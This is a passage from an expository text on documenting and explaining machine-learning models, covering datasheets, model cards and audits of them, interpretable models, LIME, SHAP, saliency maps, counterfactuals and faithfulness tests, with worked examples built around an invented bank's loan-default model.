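A datasheet fills much of this gap because it describes a dataset rather than a model. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. They wanted each dataset to have a document describing its purpose, contents, collection method and recommended uses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also lists preprocessing, labelling, maintenance and out-of-scope uses among a datasheet's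 subjects. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) quotes concrete questions from the template, such as whether the data are a sample from a larger set and whether information about people came from them directly or through third parties. If the bank later builds a second model from the same loans, it can reuse the datasheet but will need a new model card.

TRIPOD+AI is a guideline for writing research papers about clinical prediction models. According to *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)*, the original 2015 TRIPOD checklist had 22 items and responded to reviews that found papers leaving out key facts, such as the target population and the content of the model. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updated the guidance to cover machine learning as well as older regression methods. A paper that follows it lets other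 researchers judge how a study was done and how far to believe its accuracy figures. But a hospital may buy a model that no paper describes, and a paper doesn't change when the developer updates the model.

None of these documents is mainly for the person who must act on an output within minutes. DIHI's one-page "Model Facts" label for its sepsis model comes closer. According to *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, the label is meant to tell front-line clinicians how and when to use, or not use, a model's output. It has sections for directions and warnings, like a medicine label.

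### A card for the bank's model

A short card for the invented bank, with the most important provenance facts added, might look like this.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision supported | Whether to grant a personal loan of up to $20,000 |
| Users | Trained loan officers, who may overrule the model |
| Intended applicants | Salaried employees |
| Do not use for | Mortgages, business loans, setting interest rates, self-employed applicants |
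| Outcome predicted | At least 90 days behind within two years; the model does not estimate how much money the bank would lose |
| Training data | 40,000 of the bank's own loans, made from 2015 to 2019; income taken from payslips |
| Missing groups | Self-employed people, and applicants whom the bank refused |
| Known data problems | Payment pauses in 2020 counted as payments; no credit file counted as no late payments |
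| Test | 10,000 other loans from the same years: average estimate 8 per cent, actual defaults 8 per cent |
| Weak spot | First-time borrowers: average estimate 9 per cent, actual defaults 13 per cent |

Suppose a branch manager decides to use the estimates to set interest rates. Two applicants each want $10,000 and each have a 10 per cent chance of default. If they default, the first will probably do so early, when she still owes $9,000, and the second late, when he owes $2,000. If the bank recovers nothing after a default, its expected loss is $900 on the first loan and $200 on the second, yet the manager would charge both the same rate. The card rules out this use and gives the reason under "outcome predicted". A local explanation would correctly list the inputs behind each 10 per cent estimate, and the manager could read it without noticing the problem.

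In another branch, an officer enters the details of a self-employed plumber who had a very good year. The model puts his chance of default at 6 per cent, and a feature attribution gives his high income and eight years in the job as the main reasons. Both outputs accurately report what the model computed and sound reassuring, but the model learned how income relates to default from people with payslips, whose pay tends to be steadier from year to year than a plumber's profits. The 6 per cent might still be about right, but nobody has tested the model on people like him, so the officer should assess him some other way.

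The card would not help the officer with a salaried applicant whose record wrongly includes someone else's late payments, because the card does not cover errors in individual records.

### How complete are real documents?

Most of the audits look at Hugging Face, a public website where developers share models. The largest early one, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), used data from October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (about 43 per cent) had a card, but these accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. Keyword searches showed that developers had filled in a training section in 74.3 per cent of cards, a limitations section in 17.4 per cent and an evaluation section in 15.4 per cent. Limitations and evaluation sections were more common among the 100 most downloaded models, at 39 per cent and 47 per cent.

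A filled-in section of a model card does not always contain the information named in its heading. Only 32.7 per cent of the training sections discussed the training data, while more gave technical settings such as batch size. Multiplying 32.7 per cent by the share of cards with a filled-in training section shows that about a quarter of all cards described their data there. Warnings about misuse appeared in only 8.1 per cent of the sections on uses.

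Later audits still find information missing from model cards, but they measure different things and so can't establish a trend. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) checked cards by hand and found that about 74 per cent had no information about evaluation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90 per cent of 100 cards. The two samples probably differ a good deal, since it is unlikely that both figures describe the typical card. Even in the better-documented sample, several items that matter for safe use appeared in fewer than half of the cards, and over 80 per cent of the cards had nothing on interpretability.

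Two audits from 2026 also had mixed results. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) scored 97,940 inventories that software had generated from Hugging Face pages. Model-card documentation was the least complete category, with a mean score of 19.5 per cent, though some of the missing information may exist in a form that the software could not extract. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined a tiny sample of 18 popular cards and found nothing about intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in six of them, even though popular models are the most likely to have good cards.

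These audits cover documents that developers mostly write voluntarily, often for general-purpose language or image models, so they reveal little about the cards that hospital suppliers are required to provide until HTI-5 takes effect. Reporting on published medical models also has gaps. *Prediction Models for Postoperative Delirium Among Cancer Patients*, a review from July 2026, found that most studies clearly reported how they assessed the outcome, but many only partly explained how they defined the inputs or handled missing data. Only a minority tested the model on outside patients.

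### Do users read them and act on them?

Few studies appear to have examined whether users open these documents, understand them or change a decision because of them. The existing evidence is mostly indirect.

Liang and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on model cards. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and the researchers compared their downloads over the next three weeks with those of 92 similar models. In the first batch, which had 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29 per cent, while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the second batch, which had 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2 per cent, against 2.4 per cent in the comparison group. The researchers suspect that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the larger batch, but the sample is small and the results conflict.

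Downloads are also a poor measure of whether a card is effective. A card that persuades someone not to use a model for the wrong purpose would reduce downloads. The 29 per cent rise could have happened because people understood the models better, or only because a page with more text looked more trustworthy.

*Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* describes work by Crisan and colleagues, who built interactive model cards for analysts without AI expertise and collected their feedback. Such feedback helps improve a card's design, but it can't show whether the analysts would then avoid misusing a model. In hospitals, few clinicians may have had the chance to use model cards for this purpose. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a European interview study from October 2026, reports that the cards are not yet widely used and that clinicians lack the training,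 time and manufacturer information to check AI tools themselves.

ONC proposed to repeal the 31 source attributes. According to Healthcare Dive, the agency cited "no publicly available evidence" that the disclosures had improved patient care, for example by leading to the removal of deficient or untested algorithms.

Testing the card's effect directly would not be hard. Researchers could give loan officers or clinicians a set of cases, some outside the model's stated scope, and show the card to only half the participants. They could then compare how often each group relied on the model when it should not have, and how often each group avoided using the model when it was sound.

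## How can a model's inputs be related to its outputs?

Even with a perfect model card, the bank's loan officer wouldn't know why one applicant's estimate is 40 per cent and another's is 12. She could see why directly from an interpretable model, but she would need a post hoc explanation for a more complicated one. Researchers disagree about how much using an interpretable model reduces accuracy.

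### Logistic regression and scorecards

A simplified version of the bank's model, without income, is small enough to work by hand. It is a logistic regression, so it multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

log-odds of default = −3 + 0.04 × debt ratio (%) + 0.8 × late payments − 0.1 × years in job

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of no default. Log-odds of zero mean a 50 per cent chance, and negative log-odds mean a lower one. The program turns log-odds of z back into a chance by computing 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

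A new applicant has a debt ratio of 50 per cent, one late payment and two years in her job. Her log-odds of default are −3 + 2 + 0.8 − 0.2 = −0.4, which corresponds to a 40 per cent chance. The average applicant has a debt ratio of 30 per cent, 0.5 late payments and six years in the job. The log-odds are then −3 + 1.2 + 0.4 − 0.6 = −2.0, or a 12 per cent chance.

The gap between them is 1.6. Her debt ratio is 20 points higher, which accounts for 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 of it. She also has half a late payment more and four fewer years in the job, which account for 0.4 each. Debt therefore explains half the gap, and the other two inputs explain a quarter each. This local explanation is faithful because it uses the same arithmetic as the model.

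The weights also serve as a global explanation, since one more late payment adds 0.8 to anyone's log-odds. But the effect on the percentage varies. The extra late payment would raise this applicant's estimate from 40 to 60 per cent, but the average applicant's only from 12 to 23.

A scorecard simplifies such a formula so that a clerk can work it out on paper. Suppose the bank treats 0.4 of log-odds as one point. It can then give one point for every full 10 per cent of debt ratio and two for each late payment, and take one off for every four full years in the job. The applicant gets 5 + 2 = 7 points, so her log-odds are −3 + 7 × 0.4 = −0.2 and her chance of default is 45 per cent. Rounding raises her estimated risk by five percentage points because her two years in the job no longer count.

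Rudin warns that rounding a regression this way does not tend to give accurate models. She describes RiskSLIM, an algorithm that searches directly for the best whole-number points and penalises every extra item on the card. One of its scorecards estimates the risk of rearrest within three years of release, using five facts about a person's age and earlier arrests. A score of 1 means a 50 per cent risk, 2 means 73.1 per cent and 3 means 88.1 per cent. Each point adds 1 to the log-odds, so the card is still a logistic regression.

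### Decision trees and additive models

A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions. In a small tree for the bank, the first question might be whether the applicant has two or more late payments. If she does, her estimate is 35 per cent. If she doesn't, the next question is whether her debt ratio is above 45 per cent. Her estimate is 25 per cent if it is and 8 per cent if it isn't. The applicant with one late payment and a debt ratio of 50 per cent gets an estimate of 25 per cent, and her path through the tree is the explanation.

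This tree uses debt only for people with fewer than two late payments, a combination that the regression above cannot express. But its estimate jumps from 8 to 25 per cent between debt ratios of 45 and 46, which is hard to justify to someone just over the threshold.

Older algorithms build trees by choosing the best next question without looking ahead. According to Rudin, they may use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. Newer ones look for the best tree or list of rules as a whole, by minimising this sum:

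share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of conditions

The developer chooses λ. At 0.01, a condition stays in the model only if it removes at least one percentage point of error.

An additive model keeps the regression's structure but replaces each fixed weight with a curve:

log-odds = constant + f₁(debt ratio) + f₂(late payments) + f₃(years in job)

Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022) call these curves shape functions in *GAM(e) changer or not?*. They can take any form that the data support. In the regression, the twentieth year in a job lowers the log-odds by as much as the first, which is hard to believe. An additive model could learn that the benefit stops after the third year, and the officer could see this on a chart. To explain one applicant's estimate, she reads one value off each curve and adds them up. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a popular additive model,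 can also include terms for pairs of inputs, which developers draw as coloured grids.

In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict the output of a small neural network with six inputs, using weights, rules in the form of a decision tree, or both. Weights helped most when the network rated wines, where the inputs had roughly straight-line effects, and rules helped most when it classified mushrooms, where the effects were not straight-line. People predicted less accurately when they had to recall the rules from memory than when they could read them. They also found it harder to change an input so that the output would flip than to predict the output. These results don't show whether people could tell when the model was wrong.

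### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin opposes using complicated models in high-stakes decisions partly because a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also argues that people can combine a simple model with facts it does not have. Suppose the loan officer learns that the applicant's late payment was the bank's own mistake. With the regression, she can take 0.8 off the log-odds and get −1.2, a 23 per cent chance of default. If the applicant has also just inherited money, she can at least see that the formula has no term for that. With a model she can't read, she wouldn't know whether it already accounted for the inheritance through another input.

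Simple models also need fewer facts, so there are fewer chances to enter one wrongly. COMPAS, the proprietary score used in US courts, needs more than 130. Rudin calculates that if staff enter 1 per cent of them wrongly, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error. She compares COMPAS with three rules that an algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. They predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. The rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on those data.

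She offers a reason to expect such results elsewhere. For many datasets, a large number of different models are almost equally accurate. She calls these models the Rashomon set. The larger this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. An accurate simple model is therefore plausible, but not guaranteed for any particular dataset, and finding one can take a lot of computing.

Rudin also thinks that interpretability can improve accuracy. On a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' accuracy differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained far more accuracy by reading its models to find faults in the data, then correcting them. FICO's 2018 credit-scoring competition asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. An interpretable additive model won one of the prizes, and Rudin reports no difference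 in performance between the interpretable models and the explained black boxes.

She suggests forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her milder proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The bank would then have to try an interpretable model, and its regulator could judge whether the black box's extra accuracy was worth having.

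### How much accuracy do interpretable models cost?

The usual reply to Rudin is that some patterns are too complicated for a simple model. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of the field, accepts that complex models aren't necessarily more accurate. They can be only if the true relationship is complex and the data cover a wide range of values and are plentiful enough to fit a complex model. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy where the outcome depends mainly on combinations of inputs. They remain competitive with neural networks on tables of data, particularly small ones.

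Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They concluded that there was "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. This rules out the claim that an interpretable model must always be less accurate, but it may still be less accurate on some datasets.

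*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of how much error differs between kinds of model. It tested 16 kinds, carefully tuned, on 51 datasets picked by hand from 1,053 candidates. On average, the best method for each dataset made 15 per cent less error than a tuned EBM and 31 per cent less than a tuned linear model. No method is best on every dataset, so it is fairer to compare these two models with a strong all-round method such as CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. The best method for each dataset made 8 per cent less error than CatBoost on average.

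Averages hide large differences between datasets. For the three credit datasets in the table below, the score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one, so higher is better. For the other two datasets, the score is the typical size of the error, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Linear model | EBM | Best tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
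| GiveMeSomeCredit | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Credit card default | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.788 |
| credit-g (1,000 German loans) | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.795 |
| Aerofoil noise | 4.75 | 1.96 | 1.11 |
| Diamond prices | 1,143 | 614 | 521 |

In GiveMeSomeCredit, the best model ranks about 867 out of 1,000 pairs of borrowers correctly, and the EBM about 865. In credit-g the gap is larger, but so is the variation between repeated tests of the same model. A bank would struggle to justify a black box by these differences, although they might be worth money to a very large lender. For aerofoil noise, the EBM's error is 76 per cent larger than the best model's, so an engineer would have good reason to reject the EBM.

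The linear model does noticeably worse than the EBM on two of the three credit datasets. This probably overstates how much accuracy simple models lose in practice, because Erickson and colleagues compared the models without reworking the inputs first. Lenders often sort income or debt into bands before fitting a scorecard, which lets a linear formula follow a curve. Rudin's claim is about data after that kind of preparation, and Erickson and colleagues agree that such preparation could change the ranking. They also left out datasets that need a test on later periods, the test a bank would care about most. Newer models may have widened the gap since 2025.

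So for ordinary credit data Rudin seems to be right, at least about additive models. However, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes interpretable models that a person can work through as a whole, such as a small tree, from those whose parts she can understand one at a time, and it puts the EBM in the second group. An EBM with 40 curves would fail Lipton's test, which requires that someone can work through every step in a reasonable time. Most of the good accuracy results are for models that an analyst can inspect curve by curve, but a loan officer may not find these models simple.

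There is also no standard interpretable model for the bank to adopt. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, but did not compare them to black boxes. When the task was to predict a quantity, EBMs and a method that searches for short mathematical formulas usually performed best. When it was to predict one of two outcomes, such as default or repayment, no method was reliably best, and the dataset's characteristics did not help the researchers predict which would be, so the bank would have to try several. Methods restricted to small models also took much longer to train.

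### LIME

Many organisations already use a complicated model, or buy one that they can run but not read. They need a post hoc method, and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) requires nothing except the ability to run the model. It builds a simple formula that only has to match the model near one case. Suppose the bank has replaced its regression with a combination of several hundred decision trees. For one applicant, the steps are:

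1. Invent a few thousand similar applicants by randomly changing her debt ratio, late payments and years in the job.
2. Run the bank's model on each of them and record its estimates.
3. Give each invented applicant a weight, which is larger the more closely she resembles the real one.
4. Fit a linear formula to the estimates, so that errors on close neighbours count most.
5. Report the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

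In symbols, if f is the bank's model and g the simple formula, LIME chooses g to minimise

Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for using many inputs

where the sum runs over the invented applicants z, and w(z) is each one's weight.

The regression from earlier can be used to check LIME, because its correct answer is easy to work out. Near the applicant with the 40 per cent estimate, each extra point of debt ratio adds about 1 percentage point to the chance of default. Near the average applicant, it adds only about 0.4. LIME should return different coefficients for the two applicants, and both sets would be right, because the estimated chance changes fastest in the middle of its range. An officer who learned from one case that a point of debt ratio adds a point of risk would be wrong to assume the same for the next.

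For text or photographs, LIME hides some words or image patches instead of changing numbers. For every type of input, someone must decide which altered versions count as close to the original, and that choice can affect the explanation.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values divide the difference between one output and a reference output among the model's inputs. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the underlying rule in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, the rule treats the inputs as the team members and the difference as their winnings.

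The model's estimate is 40 per cent for the applicant and 12 per cent for the average applicant. Shapley values divide the 28-point difference among her debt ratio, late payments and years in the job. The calculation starts with the average applicant's facts and replaces them with hers one at a time, noting how much the estimate rises at each step. The rise depends on the order. Her debt ratio adds 11 points if it goes in first (from 12 to 23 per cent), 14 if it goes in second, and 17 if it goes in last (from 23 to 40 per cent). A fact's Shapley value is its average rise over every possible order, which is 14 points for her debt ratio and 7 each for late payments and years in the job. The three values add up to 28.

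The general formula for input i, out of n inputs, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

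On the log-odds scale, the regression gives the same result in any order because it only adds. The Shapley values are then 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, the same as in the calculation by hand.

The method also divides credit between inputs that act together. Suppose the bank runs a separate fraud check that raises a flag only if an application has both a new address and a new phone number. The check outputs 1 if it raises the flag and 0 otherwise, and the reference application has neither new detail. For an application with both, adding the first detail leaves the output at 0, and adding the second raises it to 1. The formula gives the new address ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½, and it gives the new phone number the same.

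Now suppose that either fact is enough to raise the flag. For an application with both, whichever fact is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each again gets ½. An officer who saw only "½ and ½" couldn't tell whether the check needs both facts or only one. But if the new phone number turned out to be a typing mistake, the flag should disappear under the check that needs both facts and stay under the check that needs only one.

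Exact calculation soon requires a lot of computation, because 3 inputs have 8 combinations and 20 inputs have more than a million. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a set of techniques that make the calculation practical by sampling combinations or using shortcuts for particular kinds of model, such as trees. It usually draws the reference values from a sample of real cases instead of one average applicant. The developer must decide whether to allow any combination of values or only those that plausibly occur together. If people with high debt also tend to pay late, this choice can change how much of the prediction is attributed to each of those inputs.

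### Heat maps for images

A list of each pixel's contribution to a diagnosis would not help a doctor, so methods for images colour the picture instead. The simplest method calculates a gradient for each pixel, which measures how much the network's score for "pneumonia" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The pixels with the largest gradients get the strongest colours. The result is often speckled, because neighbouring pixels can have very different gradients.

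Grad-CAM gives smoother maps by working with larger patterns. The late layers of a typical image network produce coarse grids, each with high values wherever some pattern appears in the picture. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly the pneumonia score responds, on average, to changes in the grid's values. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero, and stretches the result over the original picture. Before stretching, the map is max(0, Σ αₖ × Aₖ), where Aₖ is a grid and αₖ is its weight.

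Suppose there are two grids, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. At a spot in the left lung their values are 4 and 1, so the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and the map is bright there. At a spot on the shoulder the values are 0 and 5, so the total is −1 and the map is dark.

A saliency map can reveal that a network relies on the wrong part of an image. Rudin describes a medical network that picked up on the word "portable" printed on X-rays, which indicates the type of equipment rather than the state of the patient's lungs. A doctor needs no technical training to become suspicious if the brightest area on the map is a label in the corner. But the map shows only which parts of the image were relevant to the network's output, not how the network used them.

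### Similar past cases

A loan officer might prefer to see what happened to people like the applicant. A retrieval method measures the distance between the applicant and every past borrower, then displays the closest borrowers with their outcomes. If 7 of the 20 closest defaulted, the officer can roughly estimate the applicant's risk of default at 35 per cent and can read the 20 files.

Which past cases count as similar depends on how the method measures distance. The applicant has a debt ratio of 50 per cent and one late payment. Two past borrowers had been in their jobs as long as she has. One had a debt ratio of 52 per cent and one late payment, and the other had a ratio of 50 per cent and three late payments. Each differs from her by 2 in a single input, so a naive calculation treats them as equally similar to her. Under the bank's formula, however, the extra debt changes the log-odds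 by 0.08, while the extra late payments change them by 1.6. Developers can rescale the inputs to avoid this problem. For images, they often compare the numbers that the network computes internally instead of the raw pixels, so two X-rays count as similar if the network processes them in a similar way.

In most systems, the retrieved cases accompany an estimate that the model calculated in some other way, so they don't directly explain the estimate. But a developer can also build the comparison into the model. For example, the model can use the outcomes of the nearest cases as its estimate. Rudin describes a more elaborate network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with typical parts from its training pictures, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then adds up the similarities to choose a species. She reports that such networks have been about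 as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

### Curves for the whole model

The methods so far explain one output at a time. Before the bank adopts a model, its staff will want to know how debt affects the estimates in general. A partial dependence curve shows this. The analyst takes a set of applicants, sets everyone's debt ratio to 20 per cent, leaves their other inputs alone, and averages the model's estimates. She repeats this for 30 per cent, 40 per cent and so on, then draws a line through the averages.

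The calculation can be shown with the bank's formula and two applicants. One has a late payment and two years in the job, and the other has no late payments and ten years. At a debt ratio of 20 per cent, their estimates are 17 and 4 per cent, which average about 10. At 50 per cent, they are 40 and 12 per cent, which average 26. The average curve rises by about 16 points, but the riskier applicant's estimate rises by 23 and the safer one's by only 8. Analysts can show such differences by drawing a separate line for each person.

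A partial dependence curve looks much like a curve from an additive model. However, an additive model calculates its estimates from its curves, whereas a partial dependence curve averages the estimates of a model that may work quite differently. The average can also include unrealistic cases, for example if the analyst assigns a debt ratio of 90 per cent to someone to whom no bank would have lent that much.

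Two related methods also describe a whole model. To estimate an input's importance, an analyst can shuffle its values among the applicants and measure how much the model's accuracy falls. The analyst can also train a small decision tree or regression to imitate the model's outputs, as Rawshan and colleagues did for the guides in their study.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different output. Suppose the bank also offers a smaller loan to people whose estimated chance of default is at most 30 per cent, and the applicant's is 40 per cent. A 30 per cent chance corresponds to log-odds of −0.85, so hers must fall by 0.45. Each percentage point of debt ratio adds 0.04 to the log-odds, so her debt ratio would need to be about 11 points lower (0.45 / 0.04). The bank can therefore tell her that she would have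 qualified with a debt ratio of about 39 per cent instead of 50.

For a model without a simple formula, a program has to search. It looks for the smallest change that takes the output past the limit, while keeping fixed the inputs that nobody can change, such as the applicant's age. This requires some way to compare changes in different inputs, and there is often more than one good answer. To get this applicant below the ordinary limit of 15 per cent, any of the following would do:

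- a debt ratio of 16 per cent
- 16 years in her job
- no late payments and a debt ratio of 36 per cent

The bank should presumably tell the applicant about the change she would find easiest. Rudin points out that the bank doesn't know which change that is, since one person may find it easier to save money and another to find a better job. The applicant may not know either until she tries. This is one of Rudin's reasons for thinking that counterfactuals don't make up for a black box in high-stakes decisions.

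Rules can give an applicant a similarly short answer without a search. In one of Rudin's examples, a lender refuses any applicant who meets at least one of a set of conditions, such as a recent missed payment together with a high share of troubled accounts. Even if the lender has hundreds of these conditions, it can justify the refusal by showing the applicant just one that she met. But if she met two and heard about only one, correcting that one would not get her the loan.

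### Why none of this is a claim about the borrower

"Your estimate would be 30 per cent if your debt ratio were 39 per cent" is a true statement about the bank's formula, but it does not imply that the applicant would be less likely to default if she reduced her debt.

The model learned by comparing borrowers with different debts. Its training data didn't show what happens when one borrower's debt changes and everything else stays the same. Reducing her debt would help if people with low debts repay more often because their debt payments leave them enough money to live on. It might do little if they repay more often because they are careful with money or have wealthy parents. The weight would be 0.04 in either case.

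The negative weight on years in the job is likewise no reason for her to stay at a company that is about to close. More generally, Rudin points out that an input's importance in a purely predictive model doesn't reflect its causal effect on the outcome. When inputs are correlated, equally accurate models can give them quite different weights.

The calculation also changes only the applicant's debt, but paying off a loan takes months or years, and her other inputs can change in that time. If she keeps her debt ratio at 50 per cent and pays on time for two years, her late payment will drop off the record and she will have been in the job for four years. Her log-odds will then be −3 + 2 − 0.4 = −1.4, a 20 per cent chance of default. She would qualify for the smaller loan without reducing her debt ratio, provided that the bank still used the same model.

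The same caution applies to regression weights, Shapley values and partial dependence curves. To find out whether lower debt makes people repay, the bank would need a different kind of study, such as offering cheaper refinancing to a random half of its borrowers and comparing how many in each half defaulted.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends on what the user wants to know and on how much of the model the bank can see. If a vendor only lets the bank submit applications and receive estimates, the bank can use LIME but not a gradient method.

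| Method | What it shows | What it needs | User's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | The calculation itself | The full formula, tree or curves | How did the model get this number, and what did it leave out? |
| LIME | A simple formula that matches the model near one case | The ability to run the model | Which inputs matter most for cases very like this one? |
| SHAP | Each input's share of the gap between this output and a reference | The ability to run the model, and reference cases; the fast versions also need its internals | Why is this estimate higher than usual? |
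| Gradient maps and Grad-CAM | The areas of an image that affect the score | The network's internal values and gradients | Did the model look at the right part of the picture? |
| Similar-case retrieval | Past cases close to this one, with their outcomes | Stored cases and a measure of distance | What happened to others like this? |
| Partial dependence | The average output as one input changes | The ability to run the model, and a set of cases | How does the model generally treat debt? |
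| Counterfactual explanation | A change in the inputs that would alter the output | The ability to run the model, and a list of inputs that can change | What would have led to a different result? |

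## Do these explanations describe what the model does?

Nobody can check an explanation of a large neural network by working through the network's arithmetic, as the loan officer can with the bank's regression, so researchers test explanation methods indirectly. They scramble a model and see whether its explanation changes, delete the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes, or build a fault into a model and see whether the explanation reveals it. Several popular methods have done badly, although some of the tests are flawed.

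### Scrambling the model

A network stores what it has learned in its weights. Replacing the weights with random numbers makes the outputs meaningless, so a faithful explanation should change too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heat maps this way. They randomised the layers of Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, in 17 stages, starting nearest the output. At each stage they compared the new heat map with the original. They did the same with smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and clothing.

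Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, so they passed. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it traces gradients back through the network. It failed because its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps, failed in the same way.

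The result for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one, depended on how the researchers measured similarity. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several stages. But the split between pixels that counted for and against the answer became unrelated to the original split almost immediately, which someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed.

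The researchers also shuffled the labels in the training data and trained new networks until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit, as if the digit's shape had led to the answer. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Edges often coincide with the object in the picture, so the map looks like a sensible explanation.

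*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the task. It used pictures that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network was trained to name the digit and another to name the shape, so the correct heat map was known in advance. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. Guided Backpropagation may therefore be usable when the relevant object is clearly separate from the rest of the image, which is often not true of a medical scan.

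Researchers still use the scrambling test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to the heat maps of a new image model, found little similarity between the maps before and after scrambling, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test can rule a method out, but passing it is weak evidence that a map is right. A program that drew random blotches, using the network's weights to place them, would also draw a new map after scrambling.

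### Deleting the important inputs

Deletion tests are more direct. To measure comprehensiveness, the tester removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and records how far the output falls. To measure sufficiency, the tester keeps only those inputs and checks that the output hardly changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that measures of faithfulness are not equivalent. One of them checks only that the contributions add up to the difference between the output and the reference output, a check that SHAP passes by design. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that the published criteria conflict, so a developer may be able to pick one that favours its own method.

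The result of the test also depends on what the tester puts in place of a removed input, since most models can't run with one missing. Suppose an explanation ranks debt first for the applicant with the 40 per cent estimate. Replacing her debt ratio with the average applicant's lowers her estimate to 23 per cent, while replacing her late payments with the average lowers it only to 31 per cent, so the explanation passes. But if the tester takes the replacements from an applicant with a debt ratio of 45 per cent and no late payments, the explanation fails, because replacing the debt ratio lowers the estimate only to 35 per cent, while replacing the late payments lowers it to 23 per cent.

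Testers often cover the important region of an image with a plain patch. The training images may never have included such a patch, so a fall in the network's score could come from the patch itself. One remedy is to retrain the model without the important inputs and measure how much accuracy it loses. But Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that people often use post hoc explanations because they have no access to the model, and so can't retrain it.

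*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition. An explanation counts as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, within a stated margin of error, and the model learned to handle such changes during training. If the changes are deletions, the developer has to train the model on inputs with parts masked out, which a bank that has bought a finished model cannot do.

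### A new reference case can change the main reason

Under US credit law, a lender's choice of comparison group can change the main reason for a refusal. Attribution methods that compare a case with a reference have the same problem. The earlier calculation compared the bank's applicant with the average applicant. The bank could also compare her with the applicant who has a debt ratio of 45 per cent, no late payments and four years in the job. His log-odds of default are −3 + 1.8 + 0 − 0.4 = −1.6, which is a 17 per cent chance of default, close to the bank's limit of 15 per cent.

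| Input | Her value | Average applicant | Contribution | Borderline applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio (%) | 50 | 30 | 0.8 | 45 | 0.2 |
| Late payments | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Years in job | 2 | 6 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Total gap in log-odds | | | 1.6 | | 1.2 |

Her main reason changes from debt to late payments, although the model, her facts and her 40 per cent estimate stay the same. Both explanations are faithful, but one explains why her estimate is higher than the average applicant's, and the other why it is higher than that of someone near the limit. An applicant who is told "debt" may start paying off her car, while one who is told "late payments" may look for a mistake in her record.

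The bank could remove the ambiguity by using the same reference case for everyone and stating it next to the reasons. But the bank would still choose the reference case, and it could choose one that makes its reasons sound better.

### When methods disagree

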